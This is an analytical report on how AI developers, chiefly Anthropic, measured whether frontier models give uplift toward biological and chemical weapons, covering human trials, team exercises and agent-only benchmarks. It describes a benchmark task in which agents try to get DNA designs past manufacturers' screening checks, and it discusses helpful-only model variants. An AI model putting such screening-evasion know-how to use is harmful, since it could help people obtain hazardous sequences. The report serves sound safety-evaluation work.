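Anthropic acknowledges that people with Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had three days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four. Working time was apparently the same, so the extra day mostly gave people more time to rest and think between sessions. The Opus 4.5 groups averaged 5.6 critical failures. People with Mythos Preview had fewer despite the shorter schedule, so the comparison may slightly understate the model's advantage.

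When the groups worked could matter more than the number of days. Anthropic had already published the Opus 4.6 mean in February, so those ten people evidently took part in an earlier round. Anthropic does not say whether the six controls worked in that round or alongside the Mythos Preview group. If the controls came from an earlier round, participants were not randomly assigned between the control and Mythos Preview groups, the two that matter most for the uplift, and a change in recruitment could account for part of the difference. Such a change is unlikely to account for six or seven critical failures.

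The card describes only the Mythos Preview groups as using a helpful-only model. If the people with Opus 4.6 had the ordinary version, refusals may have lowered their scores and made the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview look larger than it was. The Mythos Preview groups also used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic considers comparable to the final one based on automated tests.

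The biologists in the assisted group had search and research tools, while the agent working alone had a harness with "expanded tool access". Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the person's contribution, because the agent-alone runs both remove the person and add tools. These changes could offset each other. If the extra tools prevented one critical failure and the biologists' judgement prevented 0.7, the agent would have 0.3 fewer critical failures, which is the gap Anthropic found, even though the biologists were useful.

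Separating the effect of the harness from the effect of the person would require another group, made up of people who direct the same harness. If this group averaged 3.0 critical failures, adding the harness would have reduced assisted people's failures by 1.3 (4.3 − 3.0), and adding a person would have reduced the agent's by 1.0 (4.0 − 3.0). An average of 4.0 would mean the person made no difference to the agent's result, and 4.6 would mean the person made it worse. The trial is compatible with all three outcomes.

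This group would also matter for the safety decision, because someone with biological training who directs a capable agent may well be more dangerous than either arrangement Anthropic tested. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that getting a model's best scientific performance still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several rounds of work. If that is right, skilled people using Mythos Preview with the harness would probably have had fewer failures than the agent's 4.0.

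Such a group would not need to be large to be useful. Twelve more biologists would have been too few to detect a difference of 0.3 failures, but they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about two, which is nearly the full gap between the agent and Anthropic's threshold.

### What the agent's score suggests about expertise

Anthropic lists the protocol trial as evidence for its CB-1 threshold, which covers known biological weapons and concerns help for people with basic technical training. The trial's participants had PhD-level training. A result from the assisted group alone would be hard to apply to the threshold, because people with less training might ask worse questions and miss more errors, and their average could be far above 4.3.

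The agent-alone runs partly avoid this, because the agent's score depends much less on the user. On this task, an undergraduate who gave the agent the same instructions might get a document roughly as good as an assisted PhD biologist's. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion, but it seems to me the most important one the agent runs support.

It comes with two large reservations. First, whoever wrote the agent's instructions may have known exactly what a complete protocol should include, and a beginner might leave out half of it. Second, the protocol still has around four fatal errors. A beginner is unlikely to find them by reading, and the trial gives little reason to think that a PhD biologist would either. The participants had 16 hours and the model's help, and they left about as many errors in their own protocols. Someone would have to find the errors at the bench, where training matters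 much more.

If the threshold were for uplift in experts, the assisted group would instead be the right one to look at, and the agent runs would mainly show whether the participants had made good use of the model's abilities.

### Ten biologists write a scenario

Anthropic's second trial of Mythos Preview used a more open-ended task. Ten biologists with PhD-level training and no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe, using the model with web search and extended thinking. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the graders had judged at least one plan both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models.

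No plan met that standard. Even the best had technical gaps that specialists could spot, and the graders thought the results were similar to those of previous models. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning the premise.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. The graders had to judge from a finished plan how much the model had helped the writer, which is very difficult without knowing what the writer would have produced alone. In this report's notation, the trial gives T but not H, so it can show that the plans were poor but not how much the model improved them.

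It provides no A either, although Anthropic's summary elsewhere in the card suggests otherwise by stating that no participant "(or model in an agentic harness)" produced a plan without critical shortcomings. The detailed account of the trial mentions only the ten people and doesn't give the number of agent runs, their instructions or their grades, so the remark can't support a comparison between people and the agent.

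An agent-alone group would have been especially informative in the scenario trial, because each participant chose their own idea. The model readily went along with bad ideas, so a poor choice could ruin everything that followed. In the protocol trial, by contrast, everyone had the same goal and a published procedure to work from. An agent working alone in the scenario trial would not inherit a participant's mistaken idea, but it would have to choose one itself, and the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. A participant could greatly improve or worsen the result, depending on the person.

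There is some evidence that expertise still helped on this kind of task. More than a dozen specialists separately worked with Mythos Preview on similar scenarios, and most judged that the resulting plans had only narrow gaps. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the specialists rated plans they had helped to write, while outside graders assessed the biologists' plans. But Anthropic also notes that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and it describes the model as a multiplier of people's existing abilities. If that description is right, the near-tie between people and the agent on the protocol task would not carry over to open-ended planning.

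### From the results to CB-1 and CB-2

Results in the protocol trial fell far short of the trial's threshold, but Anthropic did not use them to argue for lighter safeguards. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the CB-1 threshold, but it applied the corresponding protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time. In its summary of the evidence, Anthropic cited the trial as a sign that the model had become better at bringing together published knowledge.

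The specialists' ratings supported the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, the specialists gave the model's help a median score of 2, defined as specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. Several experts found that the model helped most in the fields they knew least about, though one cautioned that people also find it harder to notice errors there. People who feel that an agent has made up for their lack of training may also be missing its errors.

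Treating the model as CB-1 was right on this evidence, because the trial, like the earlier ones, did not measure how much the model would help people correct a protocol's errors in the lab. Neither trial can confirm or refute Mowshowitz's expectation that Mythos Preview without safeguards would allow some groups to succeed, with great effort, where they would previously have failed.

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because it was weak at open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing hypotheses. The scenario trial and the specialists' ratings supported this conclusion. None of the specialists gave the model a 4, and Anthropic had set a minimum of one third doing so for a meaningful signal of CB-2 capability. The protocol trial has little bearing on novel weapons, because the procedure was already in the literature. Anthropic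 had used the same kind of trial to assess Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against its older, higher threshold for helping state programmes, but for Mythos Preview it used the trial to assess the lower threshold.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, not because of these results. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

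Anthropic relied on the CB-2 finding again in May 2026, when it ran no uplift trials or expert tests for Claude Opus 4.8. It argued that the earlier conclusion also applied to the new model because that model was weaker than Mythos Preview on the most relevant automated tests. This is a reasonable way to avoid expensive trials, but it made a second model's assessment depend on results from ten biologists with no control group and on the opinions of about a dozen specialists. Later in the year, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticised Anthropic for relying in this way on the subjective judgement of a few experts and for not having third parties check the conclusion, although it agreed that the model under review probably did not cross CB-2.

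## Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, June to November 2026: teams of biologists and AI specialists

In earlier trials, biologists had worked alone with the model. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with teams that combined biologists with people whose role was to get the best out of it. In the most striking result, from a harmless exercise on crop disease, two of three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. But Anthropic describes no team that worked without AI, so the exercise does not show how much the model helped.

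Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

### Fifteen people, five plans

Each team produces one plan and gets one score, so 15 people provide 15 scores when working alone but only five in teams of three. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Comparing 15 people with AI to 15 without it gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side of the measured difference. With five teams in each group, the interval is about 22 points either side. The actual loss of precision is probably smaller, because teammates correct each other and team scores may vary less than individual ones, but team trials still need more participants for the same precision.

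A control group is also harder to design, because an AI specialist has little to do in a team without AI. If researchers leave the specialist out, the control teams have one fewer person, and part of the measured uplift comes from the AI teams' extra member. Replacing the specialist with someone skilled at searching the literature would keep the teams the same size.

In return, researchers get a more realistic test of a capable group. They can also see whether people with different knowledge catch errors that one person would miss.

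### A scenario that no team completed

Five teams took part in the biological trial of Mythos 5. Each had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. Anthropic asked them to construct a scenario for a biological catastrophe, much as it had asked ten biologists working alone with Mythos Preview. Participants generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model with extended thinking, web search and research tools. Outside experts graded the results.

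The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They felt the model helped most with the later, operational stages and least with obtaining and producing the material. All five teams chose the same broad class of biological agent. Reviewers stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one.

Anthropic describes no control teams, so the uplift in this trial is the teams' own estimate. The trial gives T but not H, in the notation of the first section. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview had found it most helpful in the fields they knew least, where they were also least able to notice its errors. A mixed team partly solves this problem, because a biologist can check the biology and an operations expert can check the rest. The gaps that remain in the teams' plans are therefore more informative than those in the solo biologists' plans, because three people with different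 training missed them.

The teams may have agreed on one class of agent because the model steered them towards it, or because the published literature would lead any sensible group to the same choice. Runs of the AI agent alone and a few teams without AI would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model did steer the teams, the trial had fewer than five independent attempts at the most important decision, and attackers who relied on this model would be somewhat predictable.

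Specialists who worked with Mythos 5 outside the trial judged their own scenarios largely feasible. Anthropic had seen the same contrast with Mythos Preview, when people who helped write a plan rated it more highly than outsiders rated similar plans. The outsiders' ratings deserve more weight, though they probably rated plans by less expert writers.

### Seven chemists with the model and three without

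The chemical trial had a very small control group. Ten PhD chemists worked independently, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic calls them non-experts, presumably because they had no background in chemical weapons.

The chemists with the model generally reported moderate uplift and felt that it had made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic says the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group, but publishes no scores. With groups this small, a two-sided rank test would reach the usual 5% significance level only if the chemists with the model outscored the controls in at least 20 of the 21 possible one-to-one comparisons. That could have happened, but Anthropic may also have used "significant" in its everyday sense.

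It is also unclear what the scores measured. On the uplift scale Anthropic published in September, 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. This scale rates the help a model gave, so if the graders used it in the chemical trial, they must have adapted it for the three controls, who had no model.

The plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physical assumptions and on increases in scale that the model could not work out. Chemists in the trial, and the specialists who tested the model separately, also found arithmetic mistakes, incorrect molecular notation, and estimates that changed when they asked again. The model stated sourced and invented figures with equal confidence, and users could tell them apart only by working the figures out themselves. A chemist with a PhD can do that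 at least some of the time, so the trial gives little idea of how someone with an undergraduate degree would have fared.

Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe no other comparison of people with and without the model. The results are in the expected direction, but three controls are too few to show how large the uplift was.

### Protecting a crop

Anthropic gives more weight to a crop-protection exercise that did not involve weapons. Frontier Design, an outside group, paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an AI specialist. Each pair had 16 hours to devise new ways to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered version of a fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and two of those three were world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the pairs' plans.

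Participants and graders can discuss a harmless task freely, and leading specialists are probably easier to recruit for one. The task gave no grounds for refusal, so the pairs could use the final version of Mythos 5, whereas the scenario and chemical trials used an earlier helpful-only version. It required some of the same skills as the work that concerns Anthropic, such as combining findings from different fields into a long plan. But it involved no secrecy, dangerous materials or laboratory work, so success at it is only indirect evidence about weapons.

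Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It called the exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability, which concerns whether a model can replace rare experts.

If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that generalists do better with the model than specialists. It is stronger evidence that generalists are not far behind, because a large advantage for specialists would have made this order unlikely.

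The conclusion about expertise also assumes that the specialists would have been ahead without the model, which is plausible given their expertise, but nobody tested it. If specialists would have scored 60 without AI and generalists 30, and both scored 70 with it, the model closed a gap of 30 points. But if both would have scored 40 without AI, perhaps because the task was new to everyone, there was no gap to close. To tell these cases apart, Frontier Design would also have needed specialists and generalists who worked without the model.

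The groups may also have scored similarly because the model wrote most of every plan. If so, it mattered little which biologist took part, and the agent alone might have scored about as well. Some specialists may even have lowered their scores by overruling good suggestions, as Zhang and colleagues' novices seem to have done. Anthropic reports no runs of the agent alone here, although this was a good opportunity to do them because the task was harmless and already had graders.

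### Where the 72.5 days come from

Anthropic also reports that the pairs produced their plans in 16 hours. The expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, 72.5 on average. Anthropic cited this estimate among its strongest reasons for thinking that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities.

The card does not specify whether the graders' figure of 72.5 days is for one person or two. Two people working 16 hours each do four eight-hour days of work, so the model made the work about 18 times faster if the figure is for one person and about 36 times faster if it is for a pair. Using the graders' lowest and highest estimates, the speedup could be anywhere from 10 to 48 times.

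The more serious problem is that nobody did the task without AI, so there is no measured time to compare with the 16 hours. Instead, the graders had to guess how long someone without AI would have needed to write the plan they had just read. Their estimates may be too high, because language models produce long, detailed documents, and a team without AI might have put the same main ideas into a much shorter plan. The estimates may also be too low if the graders were thinking of a specialist, since a general microbiologist would first have to learn the field. It is also unclear how many graders there were and how much they disagreed about the same plan.

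A control group of a few pairs without AI could have worked for two weeks instead of 72 days, submitting a draft every two days for the graders to score alongside the other plans. If these pairs had reached the same quality after six days, the speed-up would have been about threefold. If they had still been far behind after two weeks, the graders' estimate would have looked much more credible. METR used a similar approach in its comparison of two models on a programming task.

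The estimate is still useful as expert opinion that the plans contained a lot of work. Even the lowest reading, tenfold, would be a large saving for people with a deadline. But the estimate concerns the time needed to write a plan, and nobody tested whether the plans would have protected rice.

### The September repeat

Frontier Design repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. It used the same fungus and 16-hour time limit.

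| | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with a plant-disease specialist | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs with a general microbiologist | 3 | 3 |
| Result | two generalist pairs beat every specialist pair | specialist pairs scored marginally higher |
| Estimated time without AI | 40 to 95 working days | not stated |
| Participants who called the task impossible without the model | not stated | 7 of 9 |

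Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. The best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. The specialists' advantage came from noticing small technical problems, such as a trade-off between two parts of the design that the model had not mentioned.

The reversal from June to September means very little, because both rounds had too few pairs to produce convincing evidence that one group was better. In June, the strongest possible result for the generalists was to have their three pairs take the top three places, which would happen by chance one time in 20. In September, with five pairs, chance would put both specialist pairs in the top two places one time in ten.

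Combining the two rounds gives a somewhat more precise estimate. If pairs' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the rounds are comparable, the 95% interval for the difference between five specialist pairs and six generalist pairs extends about 20 points either side of the estimate. A very large gap is therefore unlikely, but a gap large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

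The rounds may not be fully comparable. The June pairs used the final version of Mythos 5. In September, participants "generally" used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If the September pairs used it, they may have had more errors to catch, which would have favoured specialists.

The graders' difficulty in telling the plans apart is also weaker evidence than it seems. A grader guessing at random which two of the five plans came from specialists would be right one time in ten, so even a perfect answer would have been only moderate evidence that the plans differed.

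Frontier Design concluded, and Anthropic agrees, that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise on this task, while specialists keep a modest edge. This conclusion is more cautious than Anthropic's June statement that the model had eliminated the difference between the two groups, and it fits the results of both rounds better.

Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. There were five pairs, so one person's answer seems to be missing, and the nine presumably included four or five AI specialists. An AI specialist with no training in biology could hardly have done the task alone. The seven could have included anywhere from two to five biologists. The result would be much more informative if Anthropic had reported the biologists' answers separately.

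### What the AI specialist adds

Anthropic had reason to think that ordinary participants don't make full use of a model's capabilities. It writes that Mythos 5's capabilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered the model poorly. It expected better prompts and harnesses to reduce two common faults, inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. A biologist may not know how to manage these faults, but someone who works with language models every day probably does.

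In the protocol trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic addressed the same worry by running the agent alone in a harness with extra tools. Adding an AI specialist keeps the biologist's judgement in the process, so it comes closer to testing the strongest use of the model.

Including an AI specialist also makes the test more realistic for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. Such a team could hire someone skilled with AI far more easily than it could recruit one of the few leading scientists. A trial of biologists who use the model clumsily would understate what that team could do. Including the specialist is less realistic for CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical training, although skill with these models is becoming more common.

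But the pairs' results now also depend on the AI specialist. Each biologist apparently worked with just one, so an outsider cannot separate the specialist's skill from the biologist's. If, for example, a very good specialist adds 15 points to a plan compared with an average one, and the two best specialists happened to join two of the generalist pairs in June, that alone could have produced the surprising result. Anthropic does not explain how Frontier Design matched biologists with specialists.

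Successive models are difficult to compare because AI specialists who take part in several rounds learn how to use the models and perhaps how to do the task. If scores then rise, some of the gain may come from the specialists' experience, even though the developer reports it as an improvement in the model.

Frontier Design could reduce the problem by having each AI specialist work once with a plant expert and once with a generalist, on different tasks. It could also add two groups. Biologists working alone with the model would show what the AI specialist contributes, and AI specialists working alone with it would show what the biologist contributes. The second group matters more for risk, because if AI specialists alone matched the pairs, the model would have replaced biological training altogether for this kind of planning. That is a stronger claim than that the model lets a microbiologist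 stand in for a plant pathologist.

A little evidence suggests that training still matters. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave its own STEM Fellows, who presumably know its models well, a dangerous design task with instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed a lot to the design, but significant gaps left the Fellows' plans only marginally feasible. The Fellows reported that the model pushed back on weak ideas, but that they had to draw on their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. The experience was similar in expert tests of the same model, where users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

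### Opus 5: no people in the tests

Anthropic ran no tests with human participants for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, between the two crop exercises. It argued that such tests are expensive and that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5's capabilities.

Anthropic had made a similar argument for Opus 4.8 in May, but the case was stronger then because Opus 4.8 had scored lower than Mythos Preview on the most relevant automated tests. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 mainly because of a small experiment in which the models worked alone on a harmless design project, and because it tended to recheck its own work excessively.

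An AI specialist might have broken this habit by telling the model to stop checking and move on, but the main evidence against Opus 5 came from a setting where it worked without a person. Having two or three pairs work on the crop task would have been a fairly cheap way to find out whether a specialist could fix the problem.

The ranking also affected the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, whereas Fable 5 had additional classifiers that restrict advanced biological research. Anthropic may well have ranked the models correctly, but the case for testing with people is strongest when automated tests cannot separate two models and their ranking affects the safeguards.

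### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2: larger groups and new tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators that tested it before release. Anthropic found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemistry and biology and shared several of its weaknesses. It treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and this time applied the additional biological safeguards, although the model belongs to the cheaper Opus line.

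In November, Anthropic again released one model in two forms and kept the version with fewer biological safeguards for vetted organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The human tests had grown. The system card describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths (a group of metals).

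Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. A team with bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

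If half of these participants were AI specialists, as in the crop exercises, then at least five of the eight scientists in the first scenario and six of the eight in the second must have agreed. That is a clearer result than seven of nine, but it is still an opinion about work nobody attempted without AI, and people who worked together probably influenced each other's answers.

The graders were much less impressed than the participants. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model may therefore have saved people three weeks of work on plans that were unlikely to succeed. An estimate of time saved doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. A real team would also have to spend some of the saved time finding and fixing the faults.

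The estimates of time saved also move in an odd way from model to model:

| Model | Task | Estimated working days without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, June | crop protection | 72.5 |
| Opus 5.5, September | apparently bacteriophages | 8.4 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | apparently bacteriophages | 15 |

Anthropic considered Opus 5.5 close in capability to Mythos 5.1, which it had rated modestly above Mythos 5, so the fall from 72.5 days to 8.4 must come mostly from the task, the graders or how Anthropic phrased the question. This is a good reason not to treat 72.5 days as a property of Mythos 5. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 is more meaningful if the task and graders stayed the same, but different teams or a few longer reports could also have produced it.

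Teams also had problems with the product and its tools that, according to Anthropic, did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. SecureBio had seen a more extreme case when ChatGPT agent began answering after a single step. Such faults lower the teams' scores, so a group with a better harness might do more with the same model.

### Anthropic's reasons and the outside criticism

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but described this judgement as "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added the new classifiers to Fable 5.

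The strongest evidence against Mythos 5 reaching CB-2 was that it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed. It sometimes carried out a plan even after detecting its flaws. Anthropic added that AI models often do worse in real work than in short, well-defined tests, and that getting the best results from them takes a lot of skill.

The need for skill is the weakest of these arguments, because a well-resourced team can hire people with that skill. Anthropic included such people in its tests for this reason. The arguments about weaknesses in ideas and judgement are more convincing, because those weaknesses persisted when AI specialists and scientists worked together. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that better prompts and harnesses helped somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

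Mythos 5.1 had two further faults that count against its reaching CB-2. It occasionally misreported what a real paper had found, which only a reader who knows the field is likely to notice, though it almost never invented citations. It also wrote plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space. Most of this evidence comes from the earlier helpful-only version, which Anthropic acknowledges may have been weaker in these respects, and Anthropic is modestly less confident as a result. If the released model has better judgement, the tests were biased towards finding that it falls short.

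The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with it, but noted that it relied on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. Two of the chemists rated the model's help 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it 0. The chemists' median was therefore 3 and their mean 2, so one more expert could noticeably change these figures. The biologists' median was 2, and none of the experts gave the model a 4.

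The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts. They also worried that slow human tests would become impractical as models improve faster, and asked for new automated tests. These requests are in tension because Anthropic could not use automated tests, though quick, to separate Opus 5 from Mythos 5, and the deciding weaknesses appeared mainly when people worked with the models on open-ended problems. The larger groups in the Mythos 5.2 exercises partly address the request for more experts, though they wrote about bacteriophages and rare earths and did not assess weapons.

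The reviewers' main concern was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the judgement on CB-2. Other risks got more outside attention. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess its ability to do AI research. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 for the same ability, and Anthropic included the summary in its system card. Neither assessment covered chemical or biological weapons.

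Outsiders did take part in the biological tests. Frontier Design ran the crop exercises and offered its own interpretation, independent experts graded the plans, and a Deloitte panel probed Mythos 5. But each saw only one part of the evidence. Anthropic alone decided whether the combined evidence amounts to CB-2, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It has often acted against that interest by adding protections early, but an outside check would reduce the need to trust its judgement.

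Mowshowitz also agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. This criticism is hard to answer. Anthropic set warning thresholds in advance for the trials of Mythos Preview, but in its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 it sets them only for the automated tests. Without a threshold for the team exercises, each new model can look modestly better than the last and still pass. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

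Anthropic could quite easily set a threshold for the next round. For example, it could treat any generalist team's plan that scores 7 out of 10 for feasibility as a warning, and ask outside experts beforehand whether 7 is the right number. The reviewers suggest going further by giving an independent assessor all the unpublished data behind the decision and having Anthropic answer follow-up questions. SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review would cost far less than another round of team exercises, and the assessor could find out how many people graded the June plans and whether their 72.5 days covered one person's work or two people's.

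## Agents tested alone on biology tasks

Developers also test agents on biology tasks without human participants. Software usually grades the results, so researchers can repeat the test for every new model. Such a test gives only A. Many of these tests also include human experts' scores on the same task, but those experts work without the agent, so the difference between their scores and the agent's is not an uplift.

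### ABC-Bench

Several developers have used SecureBio's ABC-Bench to test their models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that correspond to steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it tries to get a design past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. In the third, it writes code that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA. The agent can write and run code in all three tasks and search the web in the last two. A program checks each submission against several criteria and gives partial credit for each criterion met.

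For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar industry experience who had also used Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished. They could not use AI, and the researchers checked screenshots of their work. Eight models attempted each task ten times.

| Task | People | People's average score | Agents' average scores | Agents with usable scores |
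| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing DNA pieces | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Passing manufacturers' checks | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the second task, this result covers only four agents, because GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time. The researchers excluded refusals from the scores, which makes sense for measuring ability, but it means Opus 4.6's perfect score on the first task is based on fewer than half of its attempts.

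The median expert was also easy to beat. Liu and colleagues publish the experts' average scores and the percentage of experts each model beat. On the first task, those figures are consistent only if seven of the 12 experts scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one scored 1.00, so an agent that got anything right would have beaten the median expert. By similar arithmetic, the median score on the second task was probably close to zero too.

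Comparing the agents with the best people is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat 11 of the 12 people on the first task and everyone on the other two tasks. Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5 beat only seven of the 12 on the first task.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their set-up held people back. Experts normally design DNA pieces by hand or with dedicated software, but these tasks required code, and several people made programming mistakes. People may also have had too little time, since they used nearly the full five hours on average (175 hours across about 36 attempts, two of which the researchers excluded as incomplete).

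The agents did worst on the second task, which has no published procedure to follow. Refusals by several strong models explain only part of this, since the four models that answered averaged about 0.55 on it, against 0.85 on the first task and 0.70 on the third. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems.

But the score on the second task may not mean much in practice. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's screening test, which it has long used, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work biologically and fail some that would. Anthropic's stricter rule requires a design to meet every criterion, and Mythos 5.1 achieved this for one target out of ten. With partial credit, an agent could score well without producing any design that met all the criteria.

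### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also checked whether model-written code works in a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had done well on the robot task in simulation. A person gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and a list of what each well contained. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. If the script failed to compile, the person pasted in the error message, and the model corrected each error in one round. The robot then ran the script without further changes. The researchers did this three times, and each time sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA as intended.

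This is good evidence that the skill carries over from simulation to the bench for a standard procedure, but three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The kit also included the manufacturer's test DNA, so the model did not have to plan what to join. Bad planning stopped about half of the novices who attempted DNA assembly with AI in Active Site's trial.

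Scripts succeeded more often on the real robot, where a person played a small role, than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the person kept trying each script until it compiled, whereas the model working alone did not always use the simulator to check its work. Pasting in an error message takes no knowledge of biology, so even a novice might do better with an agent than the agent does alone. That advantage would shrink as agents get better at checking their own code.

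### Can an agent operate specialised software?

Biologists increasingly use software to predict what a mutation will do or to design a new protein. Many of these programs have no simple interface, and users have to prepare the data, choose the settings and fix errors. If an agent can do all this, people who haven't been trained to do it could use the programs too.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested, for RAND, seven leading models, some closed and some with downloadable weights. First, agents with web access had to choose a suitable program for a job. Of the 61 questions, 32 were about a program's function in isolation and 29 described a biological goal with some potential for harm. The researchers asked each question both as an open question and with a list of 53 programs to choose from, and ran each version three times.

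Many models scored around 80% on the questions about function, where a random guess from the list would rarely be right. All seven models did worse on the scenarios, even after allowing for refusals, which were common among the closed models. Lee and colleagues warn that the scenarios were separate questions, not the function questions with context added. The drop may therefore be partly due to harder questions.

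Next, the agents had to use two programs. The first predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the agents had to reproduce published results with it after the researchers had removed the data tables from the paper and the code. They had to use the second to redesign a protein within set constraints. Lee and colleagues graded whether the agent carried out the right steps, not whether the resulting protein would function. Agents could do some of this work, but most were inconsistent, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes when unsupervised.

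Lee and colleagues also wrote several versions of each prompt, with increasing biological detail, to imitate users who know more. The extra detail did not reliably help, and on one protein many models seemed to do worse with it. If adding biological knowledge to the prompt helps little, a novice's request may work about as well as a biologist's. This supports the idea that A depends less on the user than T does. But even the simplest prompt came from researchers who knew exactly what the task was. The extra detail also didn't address the agents' mistakes, so better-chosen advice might have helped more.

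The study partly answers RAND's question. Agents can already find the right program for someone who does not know the field, but they can't yet reliably run it correctly, and a novice may not notice when a run has gone wrong. Lee and colleagues describe the tests as toy tasks that cover the earliest stages of using such software and involve no laboratory work. The scenario questions measure the agents' accuracy, although Lee and colleagues write that they measure the "marginal uplift" that agents may provide in choosing programs. To measure uplift, the researchers would also need to know how often people choose correctly with an agent and with a search engine alone.

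### Anthropic's long virology tasks

Anthropic developed its two long-form virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to test whether an agent can design a complex process from start to finish. It treats any score above 0.80 as notable, but has no human comparison for either task.

| Model | First task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
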